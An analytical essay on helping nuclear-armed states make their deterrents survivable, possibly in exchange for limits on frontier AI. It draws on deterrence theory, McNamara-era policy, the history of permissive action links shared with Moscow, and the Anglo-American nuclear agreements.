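# Helping Other States Secure Their Nuclear Deterrents as an Alternative to Promises of Restraint

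## Second strikes, restraint pledges and the alternative

A nuclear deterrent discourages attack because its owner could retaliate with nuclear weapons. This works only if enough of those weapons would survive the attack. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear strike a second-strike capability. Attacking an opponent's nuclear forces to prevent or limit that retaliation is called counterforce. A state that becomes very good at counterforce alarms its nuclear-armed rivals even if it has no plan to attack them. It might try to calm them with a restraint pledge, a promise not to use (or not to build) the means of disarming them. Or it might give them survivability assistance, meaning information, equipment or services that make their existing forces harder to destroy.

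Governments have helped other states secure their nuclear deterrents since the late 1950s, mostly allies and occasionally an adversary. Such help could have a new use in a trade over artificial intelligence. States that lead in AI would help other nuclear-armed states protect their deterrents, and in exchange those states would agree to forgo or limit the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. They would be giving up a technology that might have protected their own arsenals or threatened someone else's.

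### Forces that outlast an attack

In the 1950s many people believed that two nuclear-armed states deterred each other more or less automatically. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, by the RAND Corporation analyst Wohlstetter (1958), is the classic attack on that belief. One journalist he answered had claimed that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter assumed that the bombers were at ten separate points, each in a shelter that would withstand anything short of the bomb crater itself, and still put a bomber's chance of survival at around one in a million. His method of counting the weapons that would be left after an attack applies to other forces, but the one-in-a-million figure applies only to the enormous attack in his example.

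He listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must all clear. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive an attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past its defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. Survivability assistance helps mostly with the first three.

Submarines can survive a first strike because they are both hidden and mobile. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the podcast 80,000 Hours that seawater blocks radar almost completely, that only low-frequency sound travels far through it, and that modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which move between hiding places, often at night or under cloud. An attacker who knows only roughly where a truck is has to bombard the whole area where it might be, and the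 larger that area is, the more warheads the attack requires.

Hardening, which means building silos and bunkers to withstand a near miss, has lost more of its value. According to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* (NC3 is nuclear command, control and communications), more accurate weapons have largely negated it, and remote sensing is now eroding concealment and mobility as well. Very deep bunkers are an exception. Some are 700 metres down and would survive a direct hit, but they protect commanders rather than missiles.

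An early-warning system uses satellites to detect the heat of a missile launch and radars to track the missile. It gives bombers time to take off and leaders time to move, but doesn't shelter them. For a land-based missile flying between Russia and the United States, that time is less than half an hour. Warnings can also be false. In 1983, a malfunction in the Soviet Union's Oko system falsely indicated an American missile attack (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*). A state that doubts its missiles would survive an attack may plan to fire them on warning, before the enemy's missiles land, and a false alarm like this could then start a war.

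Someone must also survive to give the order and have a way to send it. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* said that the control system has to survive the attack it exists to deter. Concealment makes this harder because a well-hidden submarine is hard to contact, and Wohlstetter thought communication was a severe problem for every mobile system. Britain's submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which a commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country.

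The cost of protecting nuclear forces has changed with the technology. Wohlstetter estimated that a missile worth $16 million might destroy a bomber squadron worth half a billion, and that the attacker would still have a cost advantage of about ten to one after allowing for misses and failures. Twenty years later, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) wrote in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that a state could neutralise another's spending on a first strike by spending much less on protecting its own second strike. Missile submarines had entered service in the meantime. It would be unwise to assume that either ratio is permanent.

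### Fifty launchers

Small changes in protection can greatly affect how many launchers survive an attack. Suppose a state has 50 launchers and an attacker has a 98% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average one launcher survives (50 × 0.02), but the chance that none survives is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If better hiding lowers the attacker's chance against each launcher to 90%, the average rises to five and the chance of total loss falls to 0.90⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Without better hiding, the state would need 250 launchers to expect five survivors.

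A 36% risk of losing every launcher may seem too high to the defender, but the attacker faces a 64% chance that at least one launcher will survive to fire back. Few leaders would accept those odds unless their own survival was at stake. China seems to have lived with a similar uncertainty. Using a simplified model of a nuclear exchange, Wu (2020) concluded in *Living with Uncertainty* that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured against the Soviet Union in 1984 or against the United States in 2000 and 2010. Earlier, in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu (2013) had described the Chinese approach as denying an enemy confidence in a completely successful first strike, and added that the enemy's doubt must be large enough. Neither country attacked in those years, but this is only weak evidence that the doubt was large enough, because Moscow and Washington may not have wanted to attack anyway.

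The independence assumption carries all of this, and it is the assumption most likely to fail. Launchers of one type share a design, a communications network and a set of habits. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the attacker has made a breakthrough, a new way of tracking the trucks, say, that exposes every launcher at once. If *q* is the chance of destroying each launcher in the ordinary case and *n* is the number of launchers, the risk of losing everything becomes

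0.20 + 0.80 × *q*ⁿ

With 50 launchers, the risk is 20.4% if *q* is 0.90 and 49% if *q* is 0.98. With 500 launchers and *q* at 0.90, it falls to just above 20%, and adding more launchers cannot bring it below that level. Reducing it further requires either a second kind of force that the same breakthrough would not defeat, or learning of the flaw in time to correct it. The owner would not know whether the breakthrough existed and would have to plan as though it might.

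### What a promise leaves in place

A state that might make such a breakthrough could sincerely promise never to exploit it, but other states would have trouble relying on that promise. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon, illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather they both live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise peace. Expecting to live alongside each other for a long time doesn't help, because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly is killed and cannot punish the cheat later.

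He put the point more exactly for two states, A and B, that are dividing something of value 1. Let *p*f be A's chance of winning a war if A strikes first, and *p*s its chance if it strikes second. Let *C*A and *C*B be what the war would cost each side. A will leave the peace alone only if its share is worth more than *p*f − *C*A. B will do so only if A's share is below *p*s + *C*B. A share that satisfies both exists only when

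*p*f − *p*s < *C*A + *C*B

If the advantage of moving first exceeds the combined costs of war, no peaceful division is self-enforcing, even though both sides would prefer some divisions to fighting. A survivable force on B's side lowers *p*f, because A's first strike no longer disarms B, and raises *C*A, because B would retaliate. A pledge by A changes none of the four quantities in this inequality. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, and noted that even the leaders of 1914 did not reason that way. He thought they more likely narrow the range of possible settlements and make other disputes more dangerous. Even those effects would give a vulnerable state reason to worry about relying on a pledge.

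Growth in one side's power creates a related problem. Let A's chance of winning rise from *p*₁ today to *p*₂ tomorrow, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that each state gives to tomorrow relative to today. In Fearon's model B does better to attack now if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *C*B(1 − δ)²

If a state is patient, δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to zero, so even a modest expected decline can be a reason for war. B may have this reason even if it never expects A to attack, because it fears the terms it will have to accept once A is stronger. Fearon's example is Russia before 1914, which might have liked to assure Austria-Hungary that it would not press too hard in the Balkans as the Russian army grew, but such a deal was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies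 this reasoning to a state developing artificial superintelligence and finds a significant risk that other states would strike before it succeeded.

In Fearon's model, states know each other's motives perfectly and still cannot trust each other. Trust is harder still between real governments because their motives change. Jervis wrote that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors to a peaceful course, and a capability outlasts the government that promised not to use it. There is also usually a constituency for using it. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that the United States should improve its counterforce capabilities because technology was making other states' arsenals easier to find.

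Even a pledge not to build the means of disarming others, which sounds firmer than a pledge not to use them, would be hard to verify, because the same research often serves both attack and defence. Jervis gave the example of anti-submarine work. A state with missile submarines needs to study how an enemy might find them to know that they are safe, and what it learns will help it find the enemy's. An outsider who saw the laboratory could not tell which purpose the research served. Waiting for a test would not help much either because, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, no state can rehearse a disarming strike against the real targets.

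Restraint pledges have worked before, but under better conditions. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. For some years each had reason to feel safer in its own waters. But battleships and island forts are large, slow to build and easy to count, so a breach would have given the other side time to react. Software that searches satellite images for missile trucks has none of those properties. Su and colleagues found that multilateral talks on AI and nuclear weapons have so far centred on keeping decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control. A state could keep that promise scrupulously while learning to track every submarine its rivals possess.

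### What help changes

Fearon briefly mentions a way out of the problem of growing power. If a rising state can reliably transfer some of the sources of its strength, it may want to, because this removes the other side's reason to attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way, in which a power that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Survivability assistance would be a narrower form of compensation, in which the donor keeps its lead and its economy, and the recipient gets a force that the donor cannot disarm despite that lead.

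The main argument for this approach is that the recipient then depends on its own weapons, and much less on what the donor says or who governs the donor ten years later. Jervis gave reasons to think the benefit would spread beyond the recipient. States that can survive a surprise attack find it easier to trust others, and they need not react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. Two rivals can also have secure second strikes at the same time, which is not true of most military advantages. Some measures protect a state without threatening anyone. Jervis classed the hardening of missile sites and warning systems as purely defensive, but not highly accurate warheads or the defence of cities. A donor could reasonably use this distinction to decide what to give and what to withhold.

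A serious objection to such help is that a nuclear-armed state that no longer feared a disarming strike might put more pressure on its neighbours, and it could not credibly promise the donor that it wouldn't. Help would then shift the commitment problem from the donor to the recipient without removing it. In the best illustration, which comes from Jervis, the German foreign minister remarked in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could not come to their aid and would change their policies. The forts were defensive, but they made aggression elsewhere easier. How much this matters depends on how vulnerable the recipient was before it got help. Better protection gives a good deal of new freedom to a state that had been held back by fear of a first strike, but little to one that could already deter an attack on itself.

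A secure deterrent does not protect a state from all coercion either. In Winter-Levy's view, nuclear weapons limit how far a state can be coerced over matters such as territory or the survival of its regime. A much stronger state can still press it for lesser concessions on trade, technology or influence. A deterrent would therefore not fully reassure a recipient that worries more about peacetime pressure than about war.

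### Four kinds of help

Information is the one thing a donor can never take back. It might be general advice on which shelters withstand attack, or an account of how the donor has been finding the recipient's submarines, which would be the most valuable disclosure a rival could make. The recipient would then close the gap, so the donor would lose a real advantage, and that sacrifice is part of the disclosure's value. In Fearon's analysis of bargaining, an announcement that requires no sacrifice conveys nothing, because a state with worse intentions would make it too. Information is also the most direct answer to the breakthrough in the arithmetic above, where extra launchers were no use.

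If the donor supplies equipment, such as quieter machinery or protected radios, the recipient doesn't have to develop it. But the recipient will need spare parts, and may worry that the donor has built in a backdoor, a hidden feature that would let it disable, locate or spy on the equipment. Relying on warning data from the donor's satellites and radars makes the recipient even more dependent. The donor could cut off or falsify the data in a crisis, so a recipient with no other source of warning would again have to trust the donor's word.

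Use control covers the locks, codes and procedures that keep anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without proper authority. The best-known device is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock on the weapon. PALs do not hide or harden a launcher, but they can improve survivability indirectly, because a government that trusts its locks can scatter its weapons with less fear. Wohlstetter warned that scattering weapons and decentralising control over them raises the risk of accidents, and RAND held that widely dispersed forces need positive signals to avoid war by accident or miscalculation. PALs can also make a force more vulnerable. If the code must come from headquarters, an enemy who destroys headquarters may also disable the weapon.

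Helping a state secure its own deterrent differs from extending a nuclear umbrella, under which one state promises to retaliate on an ally's behalf. Like a pledge of restraint, an umbrella depends on trust, since the ally has to believe that its protector would risk its own cities to keep the promise. An umbrella can also make third parties less safe. Jervis observed that an American ability to answer a Soviet attack on Western Europe with strategic nuclear weapons was still a threat to the Soviet Union, though a reduced one.

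Survivability assistance also differs from helping a state get the bomb, because the recipient already has a nuclear force and the help adds no warheads to it. This distinction is clearer in strategy than in law. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises only five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons without that status, and a donor that helped one of them protect its arsenal could be accused of spreading nuclear weapons.

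## 1959 to 1963: the case for a rival's secure deterrent, and telling Moscow about weapon locks

At the end of the 1950s, American strategists supplied a reason to want an enemy's nuclear weapons to survive, which a government would need before helping to protect them. In *The Question of National Defense* (1959), the economist Oskar Morgenstern, a founder of game theory, wrote that America and the Soviet Union each had an interest in the other having an invulnerable retaliatory force. Shapley (1993), in *Promise and Power*, a biography of the American defence secretary Robert McNamara, traced the idea to Bernard Brodie's earliest work on the bomb, and thought Winston Churchill had expressed it best in 1955, when he told Parliament that safety might become "the sturdy child of terror".

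Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin turned the idea into a policy. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), they defined arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive if it comes, or cheaper to prepare for. Under this definition, strengthening the enemy's missile silos could count as arms control. Cutting the number of weapons is only one method, and sometimes a bad one, since a treaty that left each side with a few unprotected missiles might be more dangerous than no treaty.

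### The fear of being second

One premise of the argument is that states sometimes attack because they are afraid of being attacked. Suppose that in a crisis a government thinks there is a probability *p* that the other side is about to strike. If it strikes first, it will suffer losses *F* from whatever enemy weapons survive. If it waits and the attack comes, it will suffer the larger losses *S*. If it waits and nothing happens, it loses nothing. Striking first is then the lesser evil only when

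*p* > *F* / *S*

Suppose, hypothetically, that the United States would lose 10 million people if it struck a vulnerable Soviet force first, and 80 million if it waited and was struck first. A president who considered only these losses would strike if he thought a Soviet attack was more than 12.5% likely. If the Soviet Union then hardened its silos enough to raise *F*, the American loss after striking first, to 60 million, he would strike only if he thought an attack was more than 75% likely. Moscow can make the same calculation. An American attack now looks less likely, so Moscow has less reason to fire first, and Washington in turn has less to fear from Moscow. Schelling called the opposite process, in which each side's fear of attack increases the other's, the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

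The other premise is that the owner of a vulnerable force may fire it on a false warning. McNamara worried about this in his own forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966), a digest of his statements, records him explaining in January 1962 that he wanted to depend less on weapons that needed a "hair-trigger response" to survive. Bombers were the main example, because commanders had to commit them very early in a war and could not hold them back for later use. He could have 250 hardened and dispersed Minuteman missiles or six Polaris submarines for the five-year cost of one wing of B-52s, about $1.4 billion. The same reasoning applies to the enemy's forces. Americans are safer if a Soviet commander who sees an alarm on his screen can safely wait to find out whether it is false.

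### "The sooner the better"

McNamara said this about the Soviet Union in an interview with the journalist Stewart Alsop, published in the *Saturday Evening Post* dated 1 December 1962, a few weeks after the Cuban missile crisis. In a memo on the article, the CIA (1962) noted that Alsop considered it the most important piece he had ever written. Alsop had received leaked information that the Soviets were hardening their missile sites, and he suggested that this would end any American counterforce strategy. He reported that McNamara answered, in effect, "the sooner the better". McNamara explained that the United States already had a secure second strike, and that the balance might be more stable once the Soviets had one too. According to Shapley, the American right was aghast. The Strategic Air Command had spent billions of dollars and more than a decade learning to destroy those missiles,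 and the defence secretary seemed to want them to be protected.

McNamara was giving up less than his critics supposed. Shapley wrote that in July 1962 Kennedy received an intelligence review which found that the Soviets would harden some of their missile sites and might build more missile submarines. It also found that civil defence could not really protect Americans, because an attack on their cities could still kill 88 million of them. In an interview kept by the National Security Archive, McNamara later said that American superiority during the Cuban missile crisis was not usable, since enough Soviet weapons would have survived an American attack to do unacceptable damage. He had reasons to remember it that way, and a year earlier it had been less clear that enough would survive. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, the White House aide Carl Kaysen studied a surprise attack on the small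 Soviet long-range force and thought it might well succeed, though he could not rule out millions of American deaths.

McNamara was welcoming something the Soviets were already doing at their own expense. Helping them do it goes further, but a government that believes "the sooner the better" has no strategic reason to refuse if the help is inexpensive and gives away nothing else.

### How well the premises hold up

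The Cuban crisis suggests that a secure Soviet deterrent was less necessary than the argument about fear implies. Soviet long-range forces were small and fairly vulnerable in October 1962, which should have tempted Kennedy to strike first. Yet according to Shapley, McNamara privately decided during the crisis that one Soviet warhead on one American city was unacceptable. If a single warhead is enough to hold a president back, further hardening of Soviet forces adds very little to American restraint. It might still reassure Soviet leaders, who could not know how low McNamara's threshold was and had reason to worry about how few of their missiles might survive an American attack.

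Soviet vulnerability may also have helped cause the crisis. On one common interpretation, Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba partly because he had so few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. In the same National Security Archive interview, McNamara doubted that this was the primary reason. If it was even one of the reasons, an insecure Soviet deterrent made Americans less safe in 1962, as Morgenstern's argument predicts.

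The premise about haste has fared worse. By the 1970s both countries had submarines that could retaliate after any plausible attack, yet both still kept land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes. The false Soviet alarm of 1983 came years after Moscow had acquired a secure deterrent. A survivable force lets its owner wait but doesn't force a change in war plans, and military organisations seem to have been slow to change theirs. Brodie had also expected that once both sides had secure forces, neither would have any incentive to build more weapons. Instead, the Soviet stockpile grew from a few thousand warheads in the early 1960s to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. The two countries never fought a nuclear war, as the argument predicts, but several other explanations predict the same thing.

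In the inequality above, *F* is what the would-be attacker *believes* it will lose, so a Soviet silo that Washington had never heard of, or thought it could destroy, would not have restrained Washington. American intelligence happened to notice the hardening in 1962. A state that protects its missiles through secrecy must hide where they are and still convince its rivals that many of them would survive.

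### Limiting damage and protecting allies

If deterrence fails, a country that can destroy some of the enemy's missiles on the ground may lose fewer of its own people. RAND argued in 1959 that preparing to fight a general war was feasible in this limited sense. The United States would still suffer damage, but it could affect the size of the disaster and the terms on which the war ended. To do so, it would have to keep a network of forces alive and in communication for days, not just long enough to fire once. RAND therefore rejected a simple choice between aiming at cities and aiming at missiles. A Soviet force that nobody could destroy would remove much of the benefit of aiming at missiles.

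McNamara had himself planned along these lines. In the 1961 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, he chose forces that could answer a Soviet nuclear attack by first striking bomber bases and missile sites. In a June 1962 speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, he proposed that each side spare the other's cities. At about this time he was telling the public that 25 million Americans would die in a war that spared cities, and 75 million in an all-out war. Anyone who thought war fairly likely, however stable the balance, might reasonably have refused to give up the chance to save 50 million lives in order to make the balance more stable.

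But a counterforce attack saves the most lives if it comes first, because missiles that have already been launched can't be destroyed in their silos. Shapley reported that the Kremlin and other critics asked why Washington would wait for the Soviets to begin. A policy meant to limit the damage of a war therefore gave the Soviets a reason to fear one. It also created a budget problem for the Pentagon, because the Air Force used it to justify requests for more missiles and bombers.

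By 1966 McNamara had largely stopped believing that so many lives could be saved. A Joint Chiefs of Staff digest recorded his view that no American programme, even combined with a first strike, could keep deaths below some tens of millions. The Soviets had land-based missiles, submarine missiles and bombers, each of which could do severe damage on its own. They could also offset American missile defences for 10 to 20 per cent less than the defences cost. The digest disputed his conclusions and called his cuts to strategic defence unwarranted while the Soviet threat was growing. McNamara probably had the stronger argument in 1966, but it depended on costs and technology, which can change. Half a century later, Lieber and Press argued for counterforce on the ground that the technology had changed.

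Protecting allies is a harder problem for the argument because better accounting does not solve it. NATO doubted that it could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with conventional forces, so the United States threatened to use nuclear weapons first. A president would carry out this threat only if he valued Western Europe more than the losses *F* that the Soviets would inflict in return. Soviet hardening raises *F*, and the same increase that makes an American surprise attack less likely also makes the American promise to Europe less believable. Whether a rival's secure deterrent is good for a state therefore depends heavily on whether the state needs to threaten first use to protect its allies.

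McNamara's answer was to build up conventional forces. He told senators in 1961 that the United States should not have to use nuclear weapons in a limited conflict just because it lacked other means, and in 1966 he argued that nuclear weapons deter large-scale attacks but do little against lesser aggression. This policy is coherent, but someone has to pay for the soldiers, and allies have to accept a conventional war on their own territory in place of a nuclear threat that might have prevented it.

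### The N+1 country

Allies who doubted American protection could build their own nuclear forces, as Britain had done and France was doing. Wohlstetter argued against this in "Nuclear Sharing: NATO and the N+1 Country" (1961), where N is the number of countries that already have the bomb. His doubts grew out of *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which stressed how hard it was for forces based close to the enemy, including allied forces, to meet the conditions of deterrence. A small force near the Soviet Union would have only minutes of warning. It would need shelters, alert crews, and communications that worked after an attack, and these cost more than the bombs and aircraft. A country that could not afford them would have weapons that invited a strike it could not answer. McNamara made a similar argument at Ann Arbor, calling weak national nuclear forces dangerous, obsolete and costly. Shapley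 wrote that London and Paris were outraged at what they saw as an attempt to end their independent control.

Wohlstetter concluded that more countries should not acquire such forces. For a country that already has one, his reasoning can instead support survivability assistance, which would repair the weaknesses he listed. His article still raises a difficulty for extending Morgenstern's argument beyond the two superpowers. Two nuclear states make one pair, five make ten, and nine make thirty-six. India has to think about both China and Pakistan, and a force large and mobile enough to survive a Chinese attack may look to Pakistan like one that could disarm Pakistan. A donor that calms one relationship can upset another, unless it sticks to measures such as hardening that add nothing to the recipient's ability to attack.

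### From a coded switch to a sealed system

The permissive action link (PAL) came out of the same alliance problem. By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons with allied forces across Europe. American law required American custody, but at some airfields this amounted to one young American sentry standing near an allied aircraft carrying a nuclear bomb. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, saw this on a visit with members of Congress and pressed for a lock on the weapons. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, could make one. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes three disciplines that arose in the American programme: safety, which concerns accidents; security, which concerns theft; and use control, which includes PALs.

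In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. His order, *National Security Action Memorandum 160* (sanitised copy at Interhack), was titled "Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO". A permissive action link (PAL) prevents a weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. The crew does not hold the code in peacetime, and senior commanders release it with the order to fire. Many officers disliked the locks because they feared losing their independence, and because a faulty lock could leave them with a weapon that did not work in a war. But the locks let the United States spread its weapons over more sites in Europe without losing control of the distant ones.

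The earliest version, Category A, was an electromechanical switch with a single four-digit code, used on missile warheads. Category B worked much the same way but let a pilot enter the code from the cockpit. Four digits give 10,000 combinations, so someone who could try one every ten seconds would get through all of them in about 28 hours. That is long enough to stop someone acting on impulse, though perhaps not a thief who could work undisturbed. Later versions used six digits and limited the number of wrong guesses. With Category D, a weapon could also accept several codes, so that commanders could release one group of weapons without exposing the codes for the rest.

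Category F, the most advanced type in the published record, has a twelve-digit code, and the weapon disables itself after too many wrong entries. If the limit were ten tries, the chance of guessing the code would be one in a hundred billion. A thief would do better to cut the lock out, so the position of the later locks inside the weapon matters more than their longer codes. Engineers put the lock behind barriers that react to tampering and tied it so closely to the firing system that nobody can simply wire around it.

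In *The secret code is 00000000*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin responded to a claim by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, that the Strategic Air Command had set the launch code of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. Bellovin pointed out that a PAL is part of the weapon itself, whereas the Minuteman code belonged to a system that controls the launch vehicle. A launcher lock can stop an unauthorised crew from firing a missile, but it doesn't protect the warhead once somebody has removed it. If Blair was right about the zeros, the episode also shows how easily an organisation that resents a lock can defeat it.

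### What Moscow learned

The Soviet Union also had to guard against unauthorized use of its weapons, and at first it relied more on custody than on devices. Special units kept many warheads in storage, away from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. Where this was impossible, control could be weak. The Soviet submarines that sailed towards Cuba in October 1962 each carried a nuclear torpedo without a coded lock. American destroyers used small explosive charges to force one of them, B-59, to the surface. In some accounts, its captain wanted to use the torpedo until another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Washington did not know about these torpedoes at the time, but it had good reason to worry about Soviet nuclear weapons in the hands of frightened officers.

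A press article in 1961 had mentioned American work on coded locks for nuclear weapons, so a careful reader in Moscow could have known about it before Kennedy's order. But the Soviets could not tell from the article how seriously the American government took the idea.

John McNaughton gave the Soviets a better indication in December 1962, when he spoke about the locks at an international arms control symposium in Ann Arbor. He was the Pentagon's general counsel, a former Harvard law professor who worked on arms control. Humphrey (1962), *Regional Arms Control Agreements and the Economics of Disarmament*, is an address to the symposium's last general session on 20 December. McNaughton presented the locks as a step that a country could take without a treaty and that would make its enemies safer too. Because he was a senior official, his speech showed the Soviets that the United States was really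 installing the locks and did not mind their knowing. He spoke less than three weeks after the date on Alsop's article, so within one month the Pentagon had publicly welcomed a Soviet second-strike capability and described a way to keep Soviet weapons under control.

In 1963 the conversation moved to smaller gatherings. The subject of locks came up at the Pugwash conferences and in a further contact in Chicago. The conferences brought together scientists from both blocs, many of whom had access to their governments but none of whom formally spoke for them. At such meetings, an American could explain what a PAL was for and why the military had come to accept it, and a Soviet participant could ask questions without admitting to any weakness in Soviet controls.

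The United States gave Moscow the idea of weapon locks but no equipment, so the Soviets had nothing to inspect for backdoors. Their engineers could certainly build a switch that opened on a four-digit code, and once they knew it was worth having, they needed no American drawings, visits or spare parts. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has argued that transfers of this kind fail when the technology is too complex to pass on without close, trusting contact, but the early PAL was about as simple as a nuclear safeguard can be. The disclosure also posed little risk to the United States. It might have drawn Soviet attention to the commanders who held the codes, but the press had already revealed that the locks existed.

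Moscow did adopt coded locks. Later accounts of the Soviet command system, including Blair's, describe blocking devices on strategic missiles and unlocking codes that the General Staff held centrally. But much of this evidence concerns controls on launchers, which Bellovin does not count as PALs, and older tactical weapons reportedly still lacked good locks when the Soviet Union broke up. It is also hard to say how much the American disclosures contributed. The Communist Party had always distrusted its officers and had strong reasons to want central control, so it might have arrived at locks anyway. The most defensible claim is that the Americans shared a useful idea early with a government that was likely to want it, and lost almost nothing by doing so.

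### The fear of full alert

Some American officials had doubts about sharing even this much. A government that does not trust its own officers keeps its warheads locked away from its missiles and is reluctant to bring the two together in a crisis. The officials reasoned that reliable locks would let such a government attach the warheads, disperse the launchers and go to full alert, making a confrontation more dangerous even though the weapons themselves were safer.

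Part of this objection is a question of arithmetic. Let *r* be the daily risk that someone fires a given weapon on alert without authority, and let *N* be the number of weapons on alert. As long as the risk is small, the total is about *N* × *r* a day. If locks divide the risk per weapon by *k*, and the owner's new confidence multiplies the number on alert by *m*, the total becomes

(*m* / *k*) × *N* × *r*

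The locks reduce the total risk only if *k*, the factor by which they cut the risk per weapon, is larger than *m*, the factor by which Moscow increases the number of weapons on alert. If the locks cut the risk per weapon twentyfold and Moscow puts ten times as many weapons on alert, the total risk halves. If they cut it only fivefold and the increase in alert is the same, the total risk doubles. Nobody in Washington in 1963 could have known either number, but *k* was probably larger, since a coded lock is a big improvement on no lock and the number of weapons on alert can't exceed the number Moscow has.

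The arithmetic leaves out deliberate war, which a higher Soviet alert could make either less or more likely. Dispersed missiles with their warheads attached are harder to destroy, so a frightened Soviet leader would have less reason to use them at once. But the other side may read the alert as preparation for an attack. McNamara raised this danger in 1966, when he argued against sending bombers into the air as a warning during a crisis. He said the enemy might conclude "it's about time he committed suicide instead of being murdered".

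The doubters were in effect asking the United States to rely on Soviet vulnerability. Warheads in storage depots are good targets, and a force that takes hours to get ready can be attacked during those hours. Anyone who wanted to keep the option of counterforce would be sorry to lose this vulnerability, but anyone who agreed with McNamara's answer to Alsop would not, because being able to disperse weapons safely helps make a deterrent secure. The disagreement over locks was therefore largely the same as the earlier one about invulnerability.

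The Pentagon shared the information anyway because it judged an unauthorised Soviet launch to be the greater danger. Such a launch could start a general war that neither government wanted. American leaders would have had minutes to decide whether the Soviet government had ordered the launch or an officer had acted without orders, and they would have had no good way to tell.

The Soviet Union is not known to have put its whole nuclear force on full alert in any later crisis, so the particular fear of the early 1960s did not come true. But Soviet practice gradually changed, and by the 1980s missile crews kept much of the land-based force ready to launch within minutes on ordinary days, with the warheads attached. Central locks must have made the leadership more comfortable with this. Better missiles and the fear of an American first strike also encouraged it, and probably would have done so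 without the locks.

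## 1958 to 2026: American missiles for British submarines

Six months after criticising small national nuclear forces at Ann Arbor, McNamara attended the meeting in the Bahamas where Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris, one of the United States' most advanced missiles. Britain has relied on American missiles ever since, and nobody has published evidence of another state receiving as much help with its deterrent. The help went beyond survivability assistance in the strict sense, because the missiles made the British force better at reaching its targets as well as harder to destroy, and Britain used them to replace its bombers rather than to protect them.

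### A law with one ally in mind

British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs, but Congress ended the partnership with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which stopped almost all sharing of nuclear information. A revision in 1954 allowed a little sharing. Britain went ahead alone, testing a fission bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. Those tests, and the shock of the Soviet Sputnik satellite in October 1957, helped Eisenhower persuade Congress to relax the law further.

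The amendment of July 1958 let the United States give an ally weapon designs and the non-nuclear parts of weapons, but only if the ally had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Only Britain met that condition. The condition ensured that the help could not turn a non-nuclear state into a nuclear one, though a critic could fairly object that Congress was rewarding a country for having built the bomb.

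The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement a day after Eisenhower signed the amendment. Its text is in the UK Government's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958). Article I applies only while both countries belong to a mutual defence arrangement (in practice, NATO) and contribute substantially to it. Even then, each government shares only what it judges will promote its own security without unreasonable risk. Under Article II, the two decide jointly what to exchange for defence planning, training and the design of delivery systems. Either can also share weapon information that it thinks the other needs to improve its own designs. Article III authorised the sale of one complete submarine reactor, with fuel for ten years.

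Article V of the 1958 agreement rules out any transfer of atomic weapons, but the definition of a weapon excludes any separable means of carrying it, so a missile without its warhead does not count. A further agreement in 1959 let Britain buy components too. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told the House of Commons that the 1959 agreement had to lie before Congress for sixty days before it could take effect (Hansard, *Atomic Energy Anglo American Agreement*).

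### Skybolt and Nassau

Britain's deterrent was then its V-bombers. The government had been developing a land-based missile, Blue Streak, but cancelled it in 1960, partly because Soviet missiles could have destroyed it at its fixed sites. Eisenhower offered Skybolt instead, a ballistic missile that a bomber could launch about a thousand miles from its target. Macmillan let American Polaris submarines use Holy Loch in Scotland, under an understanding loosely connected to the Skybolt offer.

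Skybolt would have helped with only one of the hurdles Wohlstetter listed. A bomber carrying it could have stayed outside the heaviest Soviet air defences, but it would still have had to take off from a British runway with perhaps four minutes' warning. Keeping some bombers in the air at all times would have solved this problem, but it would have required more aircraft and crews than Britain was likely to provide.

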